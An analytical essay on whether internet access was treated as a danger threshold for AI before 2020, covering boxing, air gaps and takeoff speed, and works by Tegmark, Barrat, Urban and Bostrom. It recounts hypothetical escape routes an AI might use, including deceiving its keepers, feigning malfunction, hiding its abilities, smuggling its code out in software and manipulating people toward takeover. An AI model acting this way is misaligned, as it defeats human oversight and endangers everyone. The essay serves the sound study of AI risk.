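# Internet access as a danger threshold for AI: what was claimed before 2020

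## What would it mean for internet access to be a danger threshold?

In its simplest form, the claim is that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) becomes dangerous when someone connects it to the internet. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), later listed the corresponding rule, not to connect it, as "conventional past wisdom". Versions of the claim appeared before 2020 in books, essays, talks, films and novels, and they differ more than their shared wording suggests. "Powerful" might mean able to write decent code or able to outthink every living person. "Connects" might mean that the AI can look up a train time or that it can install software on a stranger's computer. Calling a connected AI dangerous also leaves open whether it was safe before it was connected.

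### How capable a machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do virtually all intellectual tasks about as well as a human. A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) roughly defined "far" as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also defined an intermediate level for a machine that surpasses the most intelligent human by a smaller margin.

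The usual reason for expecting AGI to lead on to superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument, which Chalmers quotes and then examines premise by premise, has three steps:

1. Imagine a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
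3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a line that Tegmark also quotes, he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing comparable across systems, and Chalmers concedes that someone might question this. He also allows that a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention could stop the process.

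None of the three steps involves a network. An intelligence explosion needs a good designer and computers to run the designs on. Chalmers even imagines the whole process, up to superintelligence, happening inside a sealed simulation, where the host computer's speed and capacity would slow it down. So keeping the machine offline mostly limits what it can do in the world, and limits its growth only indirectly, by denying it other people's hardware.

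The speed of the climb matters a good deal. A fast takeoff is a rise from below human level to far above it within hours or days. The beginners' guide *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes a slow takeoff as a very gradual rise. Chalmers thought that the last stretch, from better than human to superintelligent, might reasonably take years, and noted that some people would say days. He also gives a simple model of how design cycles could get so short. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that runs twice as fast and is 10 percent more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. In calendar time, the first design takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, and the tenth design takes about a day and a half. Chalmers says that physical limits would stop the series somewhere,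 but possibly far above human ability.

If takeoff were slow, developers could connect a weak machine to the internet, watch it improve, and disconnect it in time. In a fast takeoff, a machine that was harmless when connected could surpass every human within a day, so a rule about connection would have to apply long before anyone could see the danger.

### Boxing and the air gap

Withholding an internet connection is one form of boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through narrow channels that its makers control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the term, treated boxing as one method among several. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarizes his version as physical or informational containment that limits the machine's sensors and actuators, the parts through which it takes in information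 and acts. The same summary lists three other ways to limit a machine's abilities: rewards that humans control, inferior hardware or data, and triggers that automatically shut the machine down if it gets too dangerous. A second group of methods tries to shape the machine's goals.

An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless link between a computer and outside networks. An air gap and a box can each exist without the other. A computer with an air gap may still have a screen, a robot arm and an operator who carries files out on a memory stick. A box can be purely software on an online computer, if that software blocks everything except, say, one text file in and one text file out.

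A box that confines an AI can't be both useful and completely sealed. Chalmers points out that people must at least be able to observe what happens inside his sealed simulation, and once they do, information has come out and affected them. If the machine can also talk to its makers, it can ask them for things, such as internet access.

### Four kinds of access

An AI can have an offline copy of the web, meaning pages stored on a machine with no internet connection, as the fictional AI Prometheus does in Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The pages go out of date, and the AI cannot use them to send a message out, but it can still learn from them. Chalmers argued that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology and then behave in ways that lead its observers to release it. He concluded that a truly sealed system would have to stop information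 from leaking in as well as stop the AI from leaking out. By that standard, a machine that stores half the web is already a poor candidate for safe confinement, even if it has no internet connection.

Live reading retrieves current information, but it also sends information out. When a traveler checks on a phone whether a train is late, the railway's server receives a request. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an early AI system with roughly this kind of access. OpenAI's model answered questions using a text-based browser that could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. For that reason, the paper rated the risk that the model would exploit real-world side effects of its actions as very low.

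Buying a ticket counts as live sending and acting, because it spends money and takes a seat that somebody else may have wanted. *WebGPT* gives an example of how this differs from reading: a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the model happened to do this during training, the training process would probably reinforce it, even if no one had taught the model to do it. A few years later the concern was practical. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), a study of AI agents that operate websites, lists financial transactions and application forms among the sensitive operations, and its researchers checked every action by hand before allowing it.

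The last kind is the ability to run copies of the system on other machines. This would let an AI keep running after its makers switched off their hardware, which sending emails or buying tickets would not. It is also harder, because the system must get hold of its own program files, move them, and find computers able to run them.

A live connection can thus allow only reading, or reading and much else. Whether a read-only tool actually limits a system to reading also depends on how capable the system is. *WebGPT* concedes that a capable enough system could escalate its privileges, turning permission to read into the power to act, and judges only that its own model was far below that level.

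### Strong claim, weak claim

The strong claim is that a powerful AI is safe offline and becomes unsafe once it is connected to the internet. The weak claim is that keeping a powerful AI offline is one sensible precaution among several, and may well fail.

Bostrom gives a clear example of the weak claim in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), an excerpt from a press article. He mentions withholding internet access and robotic arms as a way to control what an AI can do, and says such limits could be useful in the early stages of development. But he says nobody can expect them to hold a superintelligence "forever, or even for a short time", because it might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out.

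The strong claim has two halves, that the offline machine is safe and that the connected one is dangerous, and people often assert one without the other. "Connecting it would be a catastrophe" asserts only the second half, so someone who holds the weak claim can say it sincerely. The instruction "do not connect it to the internet" is even less informative, since it follows from both claims. A reader needs some sign that an author thought the offline machine was safe before counting that author as a holder of the strong claim.

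The instruction can also be read as either a rule that developers should not connect a powerful AI to the internet or a forecast that they will not. If a company connects one tomorrow, the forecast is false, but the rule may still have been good advice. Chalmers kept the two separate, recommending constraints on early AI systems while warning in the same article that financial, intellectual or military competition might push developers to ignore them. A rule can also come in degrees. *WebGPT* proposes that the burden of proving web access safe should rise as models become more capable, which is less strict than a ban.

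### A threshold that moves with capability

That graded rule reflects something that short statements of the claim tend to leave out. An open garden gate matters little to the owner of a tortoise and a great deal to the owner of a greyhound. In the same way, a connection may be harmless below some level of ability and decisive above it, so that the real threshold is a combination of the two. For the strong claim, the combinations look like this:

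| Strong claim | Offline | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable than humans** | Safe | Ordinary risks, such as errors and misuse |
| **Far more capable than humans** | Safe | Catastrophic |

And for the weak claim:

| Weak claim | Offline | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable than humans** | Safe | Ordinary risks, growing with capability |
| **Far more capable than humans** | Dangerous; isolation may buy some time | Dangerous, probably sooner |

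The two claims disagree only about a superintelligence that is offline. Both predict that connecting a less capable machine would cause nothing terrible and that connecting a superintelligence would end in disaster, so neither outcome would show which claim is right. To test that, people would have to observe a superintelligence kept behind an air gap.

The tables also have no row for a machine at roughly human level, where isolation is arguably most useful. Chalmers thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence to a virtual world if it wanted to leave, but he saw better prospects for confining AI at or modestly above human level, which developers might be able to observe for at least an initial period. An author thinking of AI at that level can recommend an air gap with some confidence and still expect it to be useless later.

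### Four questions for each text

Much of the apparent agreement among writers before 2020 comes from leaving these questions unasked.

1. Which kind of connection does the author mean: an offline copy, live reading, live sending and acting, or running copies on other machines? Bostrom's remark of 2015 says only "access to the Internet", which is typical of short statements.
2. How capable is the machine? A warning about a superintelligence does not automatically apply to a chatbot, even if both are "AI".
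3. Is connection decisive? The evidence to look for is what the author says about the machine while it is still offline.
4. Does the author expect the line to hold? It can fail from either side, because developers choose to cross it or because the machine finds a way across, and an author may be hopeful about one and gloomy about the other.

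## What does the Prometheus story in Life 3.0 say about the internet?

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) told the story of one confined AI twice, with different endings. In the prelude, which Nautilus published as an excerpt, the makers of an AI called Prometheus keep it off the internet and use it to take over the world. In chapter 4, Prometheus gets out and takes over the world itself. Reading only one version could give the wrong impression that Tegmark trusted the air gap (from the prelude) or that everything went wrong once the machine got online (from chapter 4).

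### The first weekend

Prometheus is an AI built by the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company whose chief executive dreams of building AGI. The Omegas accept Good's argument about the intelligence explosion, so they focus on making Prometheus good at programming AI systems and tolerate its poor social skills. It runs in a locked room with no internet connection, but it can learn from an offline copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter, some of YouTube and much of Facebook.

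The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI, but it does thousands of person-years of work in the time it takes them to drink a Red Bull. By ten it has redesigned itself once and is still below human level. At two in the afternoon, version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks, and by nightfall version 10.0 is ready to earn money.

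If the drink lasts ten minutes and a person-year is 2,000 working hours, doing even one thousand person-years of work in that time would take twelve million programmers. The redesigns arrive at a fairly steady rate of about one an hour, and each seems to achieve more than the one before. In Chalmers' model, by contrast, the design cycles keep getting shorter.

Prometheus learns all it needs from the offline copy. On Friday it learns to read and write and finishes Wikipedia and a few million books. By Sunday morning it can watch a two-hour film and read its reviews in about a minute, and that night the team watches the first animated movie it has made, which makes some of them cry. Leonardo Impett, reviewing the book in New Left Review, objected to this kind of premise, writing that many AI researchers would question whether a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia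 and Twitter rather than by touching it. If he is right, Prometheus would have stayed fairly harmless with or without an internet connection. But his objection is about how capable the machine could become, so it leaves open what a connection would add to one that did become capable.

### Nine percent an hour

The Omegas' first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where people do small jobs such as transcribing recordings or classifying images. Version 10.0 can do about half the types of job acceptably. For each type, it writes a small program that does only that job, and the Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon. They earn more than two dollars on MTurk for every dollar of rent, and customers typically pay after about eight hours.

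The money doubles every eight hours, which is growth of about 9 percent an hour. Tegmark compares this with a normal investor who is pleased with 9 percent a year. Doubling three times a day multiplies the money by eight, so one dollar would become more than a billion dollars in ten days.

The Omegas soon find that they cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. They reach roughly that level by Sunday. If they reinvested everything from Friday evening on, a stake of about $18,000 would have been enough to reach it.

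The eight hours in this calculation are the delay before customers pay. If they had paid after four hours, the money would have doubled every four hours without Prometheus being any cleverer. The plan only requires the AI to do dull work passably for less than half the going price. The growth rate therefore mostly reflects the terms of one marketplace rather than superintelligence.

Growth slows as soon as more people are involved. The Omegas considered selling computer games, which they expected to double their money every day. The media company they start instead brings in $10 million a day within a month of its launch and over $100 million a day after three months, so its daily revenue doubles about every 18 days. Better computer hardware takes up to two years because human engineers have to understand and build what Prometheus designs. Political control takes even longer.

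The story thus has a very fast takeoff followed by a much slower takeover. Tegmark didn't present this timetable as a forecast. In a footnote to the prelude, he says he assumed the economy and technology of his own day for simplicity, although most researchers guessed that human-level AI was at least decades away. In chapter 4, he puts his scenarios at the fastest and most dramatic end of the range and asks readers to take them "with a grain of salt". He thinks they are worth studying because nobody has shown them to be extremely unlikely. He reports a major controversy among experts over whether takeoff would take days, and concludes that "we simply don't know yet".

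### What the team lets out of the room

The Omegas don't know how Prometheus' goals will change as it redesigns itself, so in addition to the air gap, they restrict what comes out of the room. Prometheus can output only messages and documents, which go to a computer the Omegas control. They then have to decide which of its products they can safely sell.

The Omegas think games look like the best business. They expect Prometheus to produce a hit in 24 hours on $1 million of computing, and they expect to earn $10 billion before long by releasing new games every day. A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks the others out of it. The Omegas can't fully understand a complicated program that Prometheus has written, so they can't be sure it won't start spreading itself once it runs on a computer with an internet connection.

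The Omegas can manage the small MTurk programs because they run them inside a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer. They call the simulated computer Pandora's Box, and it has no keyboard, screen or network. For transcription, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The Omegas' system then wipes the memory and reinstalls the program so it can't learn from one job to the next. A game can't run this way because it needs full access to the player's hardware. The Omegas also worry that a curious customer might take a game apart, find Pandora's Box and investigate what is inside.

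Their decisions over the following months look like this:

| Product or task | Does the team let Prometheus do it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and other small jobs | Yes, inside Pandora's Box | Input and output are very simple |
| Computer games | No | They need the whole computer, so no box can hold them |
| Other complex software | No | The same risk of a breakout |
| Films and text | Yes | People can watch or read them and understand what they are |
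| Buying advertisements and recruiting staff | No, the Omegas do it themselves | They don't trust Prometheus with it |
| Running robotic factories | No | Fear of a breakout |
| Research reports for human engineers | Yes | People test and build everything themselves |

The Omegas mainly draw the line between programs that nobody understands and content that people can inspect. Ruling out such programs closes off a software market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Not every refusal is about safety. In the uncut prelude (Tegmark, 2017), the Omegas also consider using Prometheus' superhuman hacking abilities to get inside information and trade on it, but decide against it because it might draw attention.

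The product rules address a risk that the instruction "do not connect it to the internet" does not cover. If the Omegas had kept their server room perfectly isolated but sold the games, programs written by Prometheus would have been running on millions of connected computers. An air gap around an AI does little if its makers install its software on computers outside it. The Omegas understand this, but even they run some of its code on Amazon's connected computers from the first evening, and rely on Pandora's Box to contain it.

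The team's inspection is also narrow. They check that a film is only a film and won't lead to a breakout, not what it might persuade millions of viewers to believe, and persuading people is the next part of the plan.

### A takeover without an escape

In the prelude, Prometheus never escapes, but the people who control it use its advice to take over, and by the end their organization alone runs the world.

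The Omegas first use their film business to pay for a worldwide network of shell companies whose employees don't know where the ideas come from. Human researchers receive reports written by Prometheus but presented as the work of colleagues at other sites. The resulting batteries, solar panels and medicines make the Omegas' companies dominant in one industry after another.

The Omegas then launch free news channels without advertisements, which they deliberately run at a loss. At first they use the channels to earn trust, and about two years after Prometheus' launch they start using them to persuade. Their online courses also help persuade people, through sequences of videos that each shift a viewer's opinion a little and lead on to the next. Prometheus advises on which politicians to expose and whom to bribe, and picks the candidates to groom for office. Parties with the Omegas' program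 win election after election, national governments shrink, and a charity called the Humanitarian Alliance gradually takes over their functions.

The Omegas depend heavily on the internet, which they use to rent computers, sell films, and distribute news and courses. Prometheus is kept offline, so it gives them text, video and plans, which they release or carry out. This air gap keeps the Omegas in control but does very little to limit what Prometheus can accomplish through them.

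Summaries tend to obscure the role of the people who control Prometheus. In Impett's account in New Left Review, Prometheus itself earns the money, publishes the films, manipulates elections and finally engineers a world state. He mentions that the computer's company runs that state, but a reader could easily picture a machine acting on its own. SuperSummary's study guide is clearer, and treats takeover by a small group controlling the AI separately from takeover by the AI.

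In the story, most people say in polls that their lives are getting better, and wars and poverty decline. Tegmark leaves the Omegas' final aims open and writes in chapter 4 that he doesn't know them. He then imagines the same takeover under a chief executive with aims like Hitler's or Stalin's. This executive could use Prometheus to read everyone's messages and track everyone's movements, or skip the elections and have it design weapons that his opponents couldn't understand. A government or a rival could also raid the building and seize the machine. In each case Prometheus can stay entirely under human control, and the danger depends on who controls it.

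### A loose end

In the prelude, the Omegas' news sites are often first with a story because Prometheus has found it through "real-time monitoring of the Internet". This contradicts the premise that Prometheus has no internet connection, and the prelude contains no explanation.

It may be a slip. It could also be explained by a one-way feed that carries data into the room and nothing out, or by a separate, smaller program that does the monitoring. Or perhaps the Omegas quietly gave Prometheus a live connection for reading, once an old copy of the web was no longer good enough. If so, they partly broke the restriction they had set on the first day, and nothing terrible happens as a result in the rest of the prelude.

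Whichever it was, the detail shows why a strict air gap is hard to maintain. An AI can write films using last year's web pages, but it needs today's to cover breaking news, which the Omegas wanted to report first. Chapter 4's surveillance state has the same problem, since a machine that follows everyone's messages and movements needs constant new data from outside.

### Why Tegmark expected Prometheus to escape

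In chapter 4, Tegmark revisits the story from Prometheus's point of view. Under the heading "Prometheus Takes Over the World", he argues that Prometheus would probably try to break out and is "highly likely" to succeed in the setup he has described.

Tegmark's argument that the machine would try to escape builds on work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and by Bostrom, and doesn't assume that the machine resents its captivity. He asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except one adult. A group of kindergartners has locked the adult in a cell and asked for help in making humanity flourish. The adult could shout instructions through the bars, but the children can't read yet, refuse to bring tools they don't understand, and veto anything that looks like an escape risk. Even an adult who fully shared their goal would want to get out, because the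 work would go faster.

Prometheus is in the same position. Suppose its goal really is to help humanity flourish as fast as possible. The Omegas have turned a business that doubled every eight hours into a project that takes many years, purely to stay in charge. Being free would speed things up and give other people less chance to stop the plan. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

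Tegmark argues, by comparison with evolution, that Prometheus would not necessarily be loyal to the people who gave it its goal. Human genes produce a desire for sex because that desire spreads the genes, yet people who understand this still use birth control. Similarly, a machine can pursue its goal regardless of why its makers chose it.

Tegmark argues that the attempt would succeed because Prometheus is more intelligent than its jailers. They can guard only against methods they have thought of, and a superintelligence would think of others. He adds that even he and his readers can find several glaring flaws in the Omegas' security. Stricter procedures would help, but he thinks the arrangement would still be fundamentally unstable, because Prometheus can offer people so much of what they want that even a whole group might change sides.

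He also doubts the line between programs and content. People in computer security used to think that downloading data was harmless and only programs were dangerous, he writes, but hackers have found ways to blur the two. Prometheus also soon produces far more material than the Omegas have time to check carefully. The rule allowing films but not games is therefore weaker than the team believes. The magazine excerpt contains only the prelude, so its readers saw the Omegas' confidence in their precautions but not Tegmark's criticism of them.

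In the escape that Tegmark describes in most detail, Prometheus deceives a member of the team and gains unrestricted internet access near the end. No one at the company decides to connect it. If the story has a decisive moment, it comes earlier, when a machine that can manipulate people gets the chance to talk to one of them.

The internet connection still makes a large difference. Once free, Prometheus has no money, supercomputer or human helpers, yet it takes over "much faster" than the Omegas did. It goes straight into computer games, a business the Omegas had refused to enter, and earns $250 million in the first week, as they had forecast. It also builds the robots they were afraid to build. The Omegas can no longer veto anything, so Prometheus's goals, whatever they are, replace theirs.

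### Strong claim or weak claim?

In Tegmark's story, the danger depends on the kind of connection. The Omegas give Prometheus half the web to read and never worry about what it might learn, but they fear that it will act online and spread to other machines. Reading seems more dangerous in Chapter 4, where what Prometheus knows about people from its stored data helps it deceive one of them.

Prometheus is, or will very soon be, a superintelligence. The Omegas cut it off from the internet while it is still slightly worse than they are at its best subject. That would be excessive if it were going to stay at that level, but it makes sense because Prometheus has redesigned itself nine times by nightfall. The book offers no argument for keeping weaker systems offline if they improve slowly.

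Tegmark is more optimistic about the Omegas than about the AI they build. Apart from the puzzle of the news monitoring, they never connect Prometheus to the internet, even with billions of dollars at stake. This restraint is easier because they have no competitors. Tegmark says the profits depend on a monopoly, and that rival companies with similar software would have pushed the price of MTurk jobs down to almost nothing. A company facing that competition might have found it much harder to stay out of the games market.

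The book comes closest to the strong claim in a line that New Left Review quotes, which says that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". This means that a connection is enough to give a machine power in the world, but it doesn't imply that a machine without one is safe.

The strong claim is hard to defend under either of two definitions of "safe." If an offline AI is safe only when it can do no great harm to the world, the prelude and its darker variations are counterexamples, because whoever owns the machine can rule everybody else. If it is safe as long as it obeys its owners, the prelude is consistent with the claim, since Prometheus obeys them throughout, but Tegmark argues in chapter 4 that a confined superintelligence would probably not stay confined. That leaves the weak claim that isolation was a sensible precaution for the Omegas. It kept them in charge for years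 in the prelude, but Tegmark did not expect it to hold.

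## What did other popular books, essays and talks say?

Other writers told this kind of story before Tegmark did in *Life 3.0* (2017). The documentary filmmaker James Barrat opened *Our Final Invention* (2013) with an AI that its makers had just disconnected from the internet. In January 2015, the blogger Tim Urban described one whose makers broke their own rule and connected it for an hour. Both men wrote for readers who knew nothing about the field, and both stories include a rule against connecting the AI, so they are the obvious places to look for the strong claim, if anyone held it.

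### The Busy Child

In Barrat's first chapter, a supercomputer runs an AI that its makers call the Busy Child. The AI is rewriting its own program to get better at learning, solving problems and making decisions. During its development, it was connected to the internet and collected an enormous amount of data on world affairs, mathematics, the arts and the sciences. The scientists disconnected it when they expected an intelligence explosion, and it now has no cable or wireless link to any other computer.

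In Tegmark's story, the Omegas keep Prometheus offline from the first day. The scientists in Barrat's story let their machine use the internet while it is weak and disconnect it when it is about to become strong. This makes sense if the danger depends on both connection and capability. They see no harm in connecting something that is, in Barrat's words, "cockroach smart, then rat smart, infant smart". For the same reason, they never try to program it to be friendly to people.

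The plan depends on disconnecting in time, and Barrat gives enough figures to show how little time there is. Each rewrite makes the machine 3 percent more intelligent and takes "just minutes". The gains compound, so after *n* rewrites its intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.03ⁿ. To find how many rewrites a thousandfold gain takes:

1.03ⁿ = 1,000, so n = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.03 ≈ 6.908 ÷ 0.02956 ≈ 234

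Barrat says the machine becomes a thousand times more intelligent than any human "in just two days", but he gives no exact time per rewrite. Counting from human level, 234 rewrites in two days would mean about 12 minutes per rewrite, so his figures are consistent. At five minutes each, the rewrites would take nineteen and a half hours.

At that pace, the machine's intelligence doubles in just under five hours. Suppose the scientists go home at midnight, when the machine is half as intelligent as they are. By the time they return at ten the next morning, it is twice as intelligent as they are. If they had planned to disconnect it at human level, they would have missed their chance, because it reached that level while they were away.

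This growth is slower than in Chalmers' model, because Barrat keeps the time per rewrite fixed. But all of it has to come from better code, because the AI stays on the same supercomputer and can't reach another one. Barrat estimates that the computer starts out at about twice the speed of a human brain, and a few paragraphs later he has the AI solving problems billions or even trillions of times faster than a person. He doesn't explain in the chapter how much the AI could improve on one computer.

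The unit is also doubtful, because the Busy Child tracks its progress with IQ tests. These compare people with one another, so no score could mean "a thousand times more intelligent". Barrat's arithmetic is loose elsewhere too. He imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves every minute and a half, and says there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Doubling at that rate would pass that number in 54 minutes. His numbers are best read as illustrations of a fast takeoff.

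### Guarded by mice

Barrat then asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice that can talk. The prisoner could promise them cheese, money or longer lives. It could offer to protect them from the cats, who are surely building an AI of their own. The human guards in his story have agreed on "one unbreakable rule", never to connect the supercomputer to any network, and he goes through the ways the machine might get around it:

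- It could be extremely friendly, or make extreme threats.
- It could play dead, or pretend to have lost its abilities, so that the scientists plug in a laptop or reconnect it to a network to find out what went wrong.
- It could compress and encrypt its own program and hide it in a gift of software for its makers.

The machine can also copy itself and have the copies play hundreds of rounds against each other to find the best plan. Barrat expects the guards to lose, and notes that the machine needs to beat them only once.

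The gift of software gets around the rule even if no one connects the supercomputer, as a computer game would have done for Prometheus. Another of Barrat's dangers might not need a network. The machine could teach people to build self-replicating molecular factories by promising that the factories would do good, and these could convert the whole planet into something more useful to the machine. Barrat places this after the escape, but his prisoner also offers the mice a blueprint for such a device while still behind bars.

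In Barrat's account, internet access gives the machine speed and safety. Once online, it could hide copies of itself in cloud servers and hacked computers, and take control of electricity, water, fuel and communications. But it seeks internet access only after it has "gained the compliance of its human guards", so they have already lost control of it before it goes online.

Barrat held the weak claim. He thought the scientists were right to disconnect the machine, but he expected it to get out anyway. The publisher's page for his book carries praise from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the risks of superintelligence. They praised the book as a whole, not any particular rule about networks.

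### Turry's hour online

Urban's version, in an essay on his site Wait But Why (2015), is the most literal. In its story, a 15-person company called Robotica is building Turry, an AI with a mechanical arm that writes marketing notes by hand. Turry's goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better. It practices on a single message: "We love our customers. ~Robotica". The engineers have uploaded thousands of handwriting samples, along with a few articles and books to help it learn English. Turry also improves its own code, and the engineers are delighted with how quickly it is progressing.

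When they ask Turry what else it needs, it asks for a large library of casual English to learn slang from. The easiest way to provide this is to connect it to the internet, but Robotica has a rule against connecting any self-learning AI. Urban adds that all AI companies in the story follow this guideline "for safety reasons", and he names no real company.

The rule covers any AI that learns by itself, however limited its capability. The engineers talk themselves into relaxing it. They reason that their competitors are close behind, the connection would be brief, they can always disconnect Turry afterward, and it is still far below human level. They could have collected some slang and uploaded it by hand for Turry to use offline, but that would have been slow and less effective. They connect Turry for an hour and then disconnect it, and nothing seems to have happened.

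A month later, everyone in the office starts coughing and dies, and by the end of the day so does everyone else on Earth. Turry goes on to cover the planet with stacks of paper, each sheet thanking Robotica's customers.

Up to this point, the story fits the strong claim exactly, since Turry did no harm while offline and one hour online led to everyone's death. Later in the essay, Urban returns to these events and explains what the engineers had missed.

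Turry was already a superintelligence when it asked for the slang. It had gone through a fast takeoff on Robotica's own computers, worked out a plan that included getting rid of people, and hidden its intelligence so that nobody would take precautions. It knew about the internet from the books the team had uploaded, and it knew there would probably be a rule against connecting it. It predicted how the engineers' discussion would go and chose a request that would lead them to break the rule. They agreed, Urban writes, "believing incorrectly that Turry wasn't nearly smart enough to do any damage".

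The engineers meant only to let Turry read blogs live, but the connection gave it every kind of access. In its hour online, it hacked into servers, power grids, banks and email systems, and tricked hundreds of people into carrying out small parts of its plan, such as delivering DNA strands to laboratories that could turn them into tiny self-copying robots. It also uploaded the key parts of its code to cloud servers. Disconnecting Turry did not stop the plan, because other people and machines were already carrying it out.

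The engineers therefore made the mistake of believing the AI was less capable than a human, in which case connecting it would have been fairly harmless. This is a good argument for keeping the original rule broad. People can follow "Never connect a self-learning AI" without knowing how clever their AI is, whereas a rule that covered only dangerous AIs would require them to know, which is especially hard if the AI has a reason to hide it.

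Urban thought that obeying the rule against internet access would not have saved the engineers. He wrote that any human attempt to contain a superintelligence, once it exists, is "laughable". Turry talked the engineers into connecting it to the internet because that was the most efficient way out, but Urban was sure there were others. For example, it might have sent out signals by moving its own electrons around, and he expected a real superintelligence to think of something much better.

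This argument is hard to weigh because, if a superintelligence can always find a method that no human could imagine, every precaution fails equally, and nobody can say whether isolating the machine is better than connecting it. The argument also applies only to a machine as far above people as Turry was. Keeping the cable unplugged might have worked for some time against a machine that was just cleverer than its engineers. Urban doesn't discuss that case, because Turry passes through that stage unnoticed. But he clearly did not believe that an offline superintelligence was safe, so his claim is also the weak one.

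A great many people first learned about the subject from this story. *Wait But Why* (Guan 2015), a short notice for the Future of Life Institute, recommended the two-part series containing it as "a perfect primer for the layperson". Tegmark had helped found the institute.

### Thirty corrections

Muehlhauser (2015) was well placed to say if Urban had got the rule wrong. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, he quoted about thirty passages from Urban's series and commented on each. He agreed with most of the series, thought it was probably among the most-read introductions to the topic in years, and admitted that some of his corrections were nit-picky. He pointed out that an African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, and that the human number is 86 billion, not 100 billion.

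He never mentioned the rule against connecting AI to the internet, but his silence is weak evidence either way. He was particular enough that he might well have corrected the rule if he had thought it was a false statement about real companies. But he may also have taken it as part of a made-up story, or not cared, since Urban himself says the rule would have failed.

Some of Muehlhauser's corrections do affect the Turry story, though. Urban had written that many groups were trying to build AI that could improve on its own. Muehlhauser replied that this was true only if Urban meant ordinary machine learning, and that almost nobody was working on the kind of self-improvement that leads to an intelligence explosion. Robotica's rule has the same ambiguity. In 2015 it would have covered a great deal of ordinary software if "self-learning" meant machine learning, but almost nothing if it meant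 AI rewriting itself to become ever more intelligent.

He also doubted that a narrow AI would reach human level by itself. He expected human engineers to do most of that work until shortly before the leading project reached AGI. On this view, a small company would not end up with a superintelligence by leaving a handwriting machine to practice. He expected self-improvement to take over after that point, but noted that a very quick rise from AGI to superintelligence was still a minority view among the experts surveyed.

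In another comment, Muehlhauser objected to Urban's description of an AI becoming 170,000 times more intelligent than a human within 90 minutes. He argued that much of what an intelligent being knows comes from interacting with the world, which can be slow. Even a one-second experiment is slow by a computer's standards. If he is right, isolation might be more effective than Barrat and Urban allowed. An AI in a sealed room, with a few uploaded books and no way to run experiments, could think through all the information it has and still not know how people will respond to an email.

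Muehlhauser objected to two passages in which Urban described Turry as a "Friendly AI" that later turned unfriendly. He explained that researchers didn't use the word that way. If an AI becomes dangerous as it grows more powerful, it was never friendly, and only lacked the power to hurt anyone. The same reasoning counts against the strong claim. If a machine's goals would lead it to kill people, keeping it offline doesn't make it safe, but only prevents it from acting on those goals while the restriction lasts.

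### Bostrom pulls out the cable

Bostrom had treated confinement at length in *Superintelligence*. In 2015 he gave a TED talk that covered it in about two minutes, and the English subtitles are available as Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. He took up the precautions that a listener might suggest and gave a reason to doubt each one:

| Precaution | Why Bostrom doubted it |
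|---|---|
| Switch the machine off | People may have come to depend on it, and it would anticipate the attempt |
| Run it inside a secure software environment | It might find a bug, as human hackers do all the time |
| Disconnect the network cable | It could talk somebody into helping it, or use its own circuits to produce radio waves |
| Open it up when it malfunctions | It might be pretending, in order to manipulate the programmers who read its code |
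| Keep it confined and build what it designs | The design could have a hidden side effect |

Bostrom introduced boxing as a way to make the job "a little bit easier", and presented the air gap as the next thing to try when the software box looks doubtful. He concluded that nobody should be confident of keeping a superintelligence locked up forever: "Sooner or later, it will out." His own answer was to build one that would still be safe after escaping, because it would share human values. He took the same view in his press article that year, and it is a clear case of the weak claim.

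One of his examples only weakly supports his claim that hackers routinely get across air gaps. In it, an employee gives her account details to somebody claiming to be from the IT department, which works because the hacker can then log in over a network. With a real air gap, the employee would have to carry something in or out, or plug something in. The example does show how easily people are talked into things, which is the part of the argument that matters most to him.

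Bostrom also explains in the talk why he spent no time on human-level machines. In his account, AI takes many years to become as intelligent as a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and still more to match the village idiot. "A few moments later", it has passed the physicist Ed Witten. If Bostrom is right about the speed, the stage at which Chalmers saw some hope for confinement would be very short, and an air gap would be of little use.

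At least one news report made the talk sound different. IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* said that the first AI to surpass human abilities would be impossible to switch off, whereas Bostrom had said that switching it off was "not necessarily so easy". The line under the headline made him seem to support boxing by offering confinement in a virtual reality simulation "from which it cannot escape" as one solution, but he had brought up that simulation to explain why he wouldn't rely on it.

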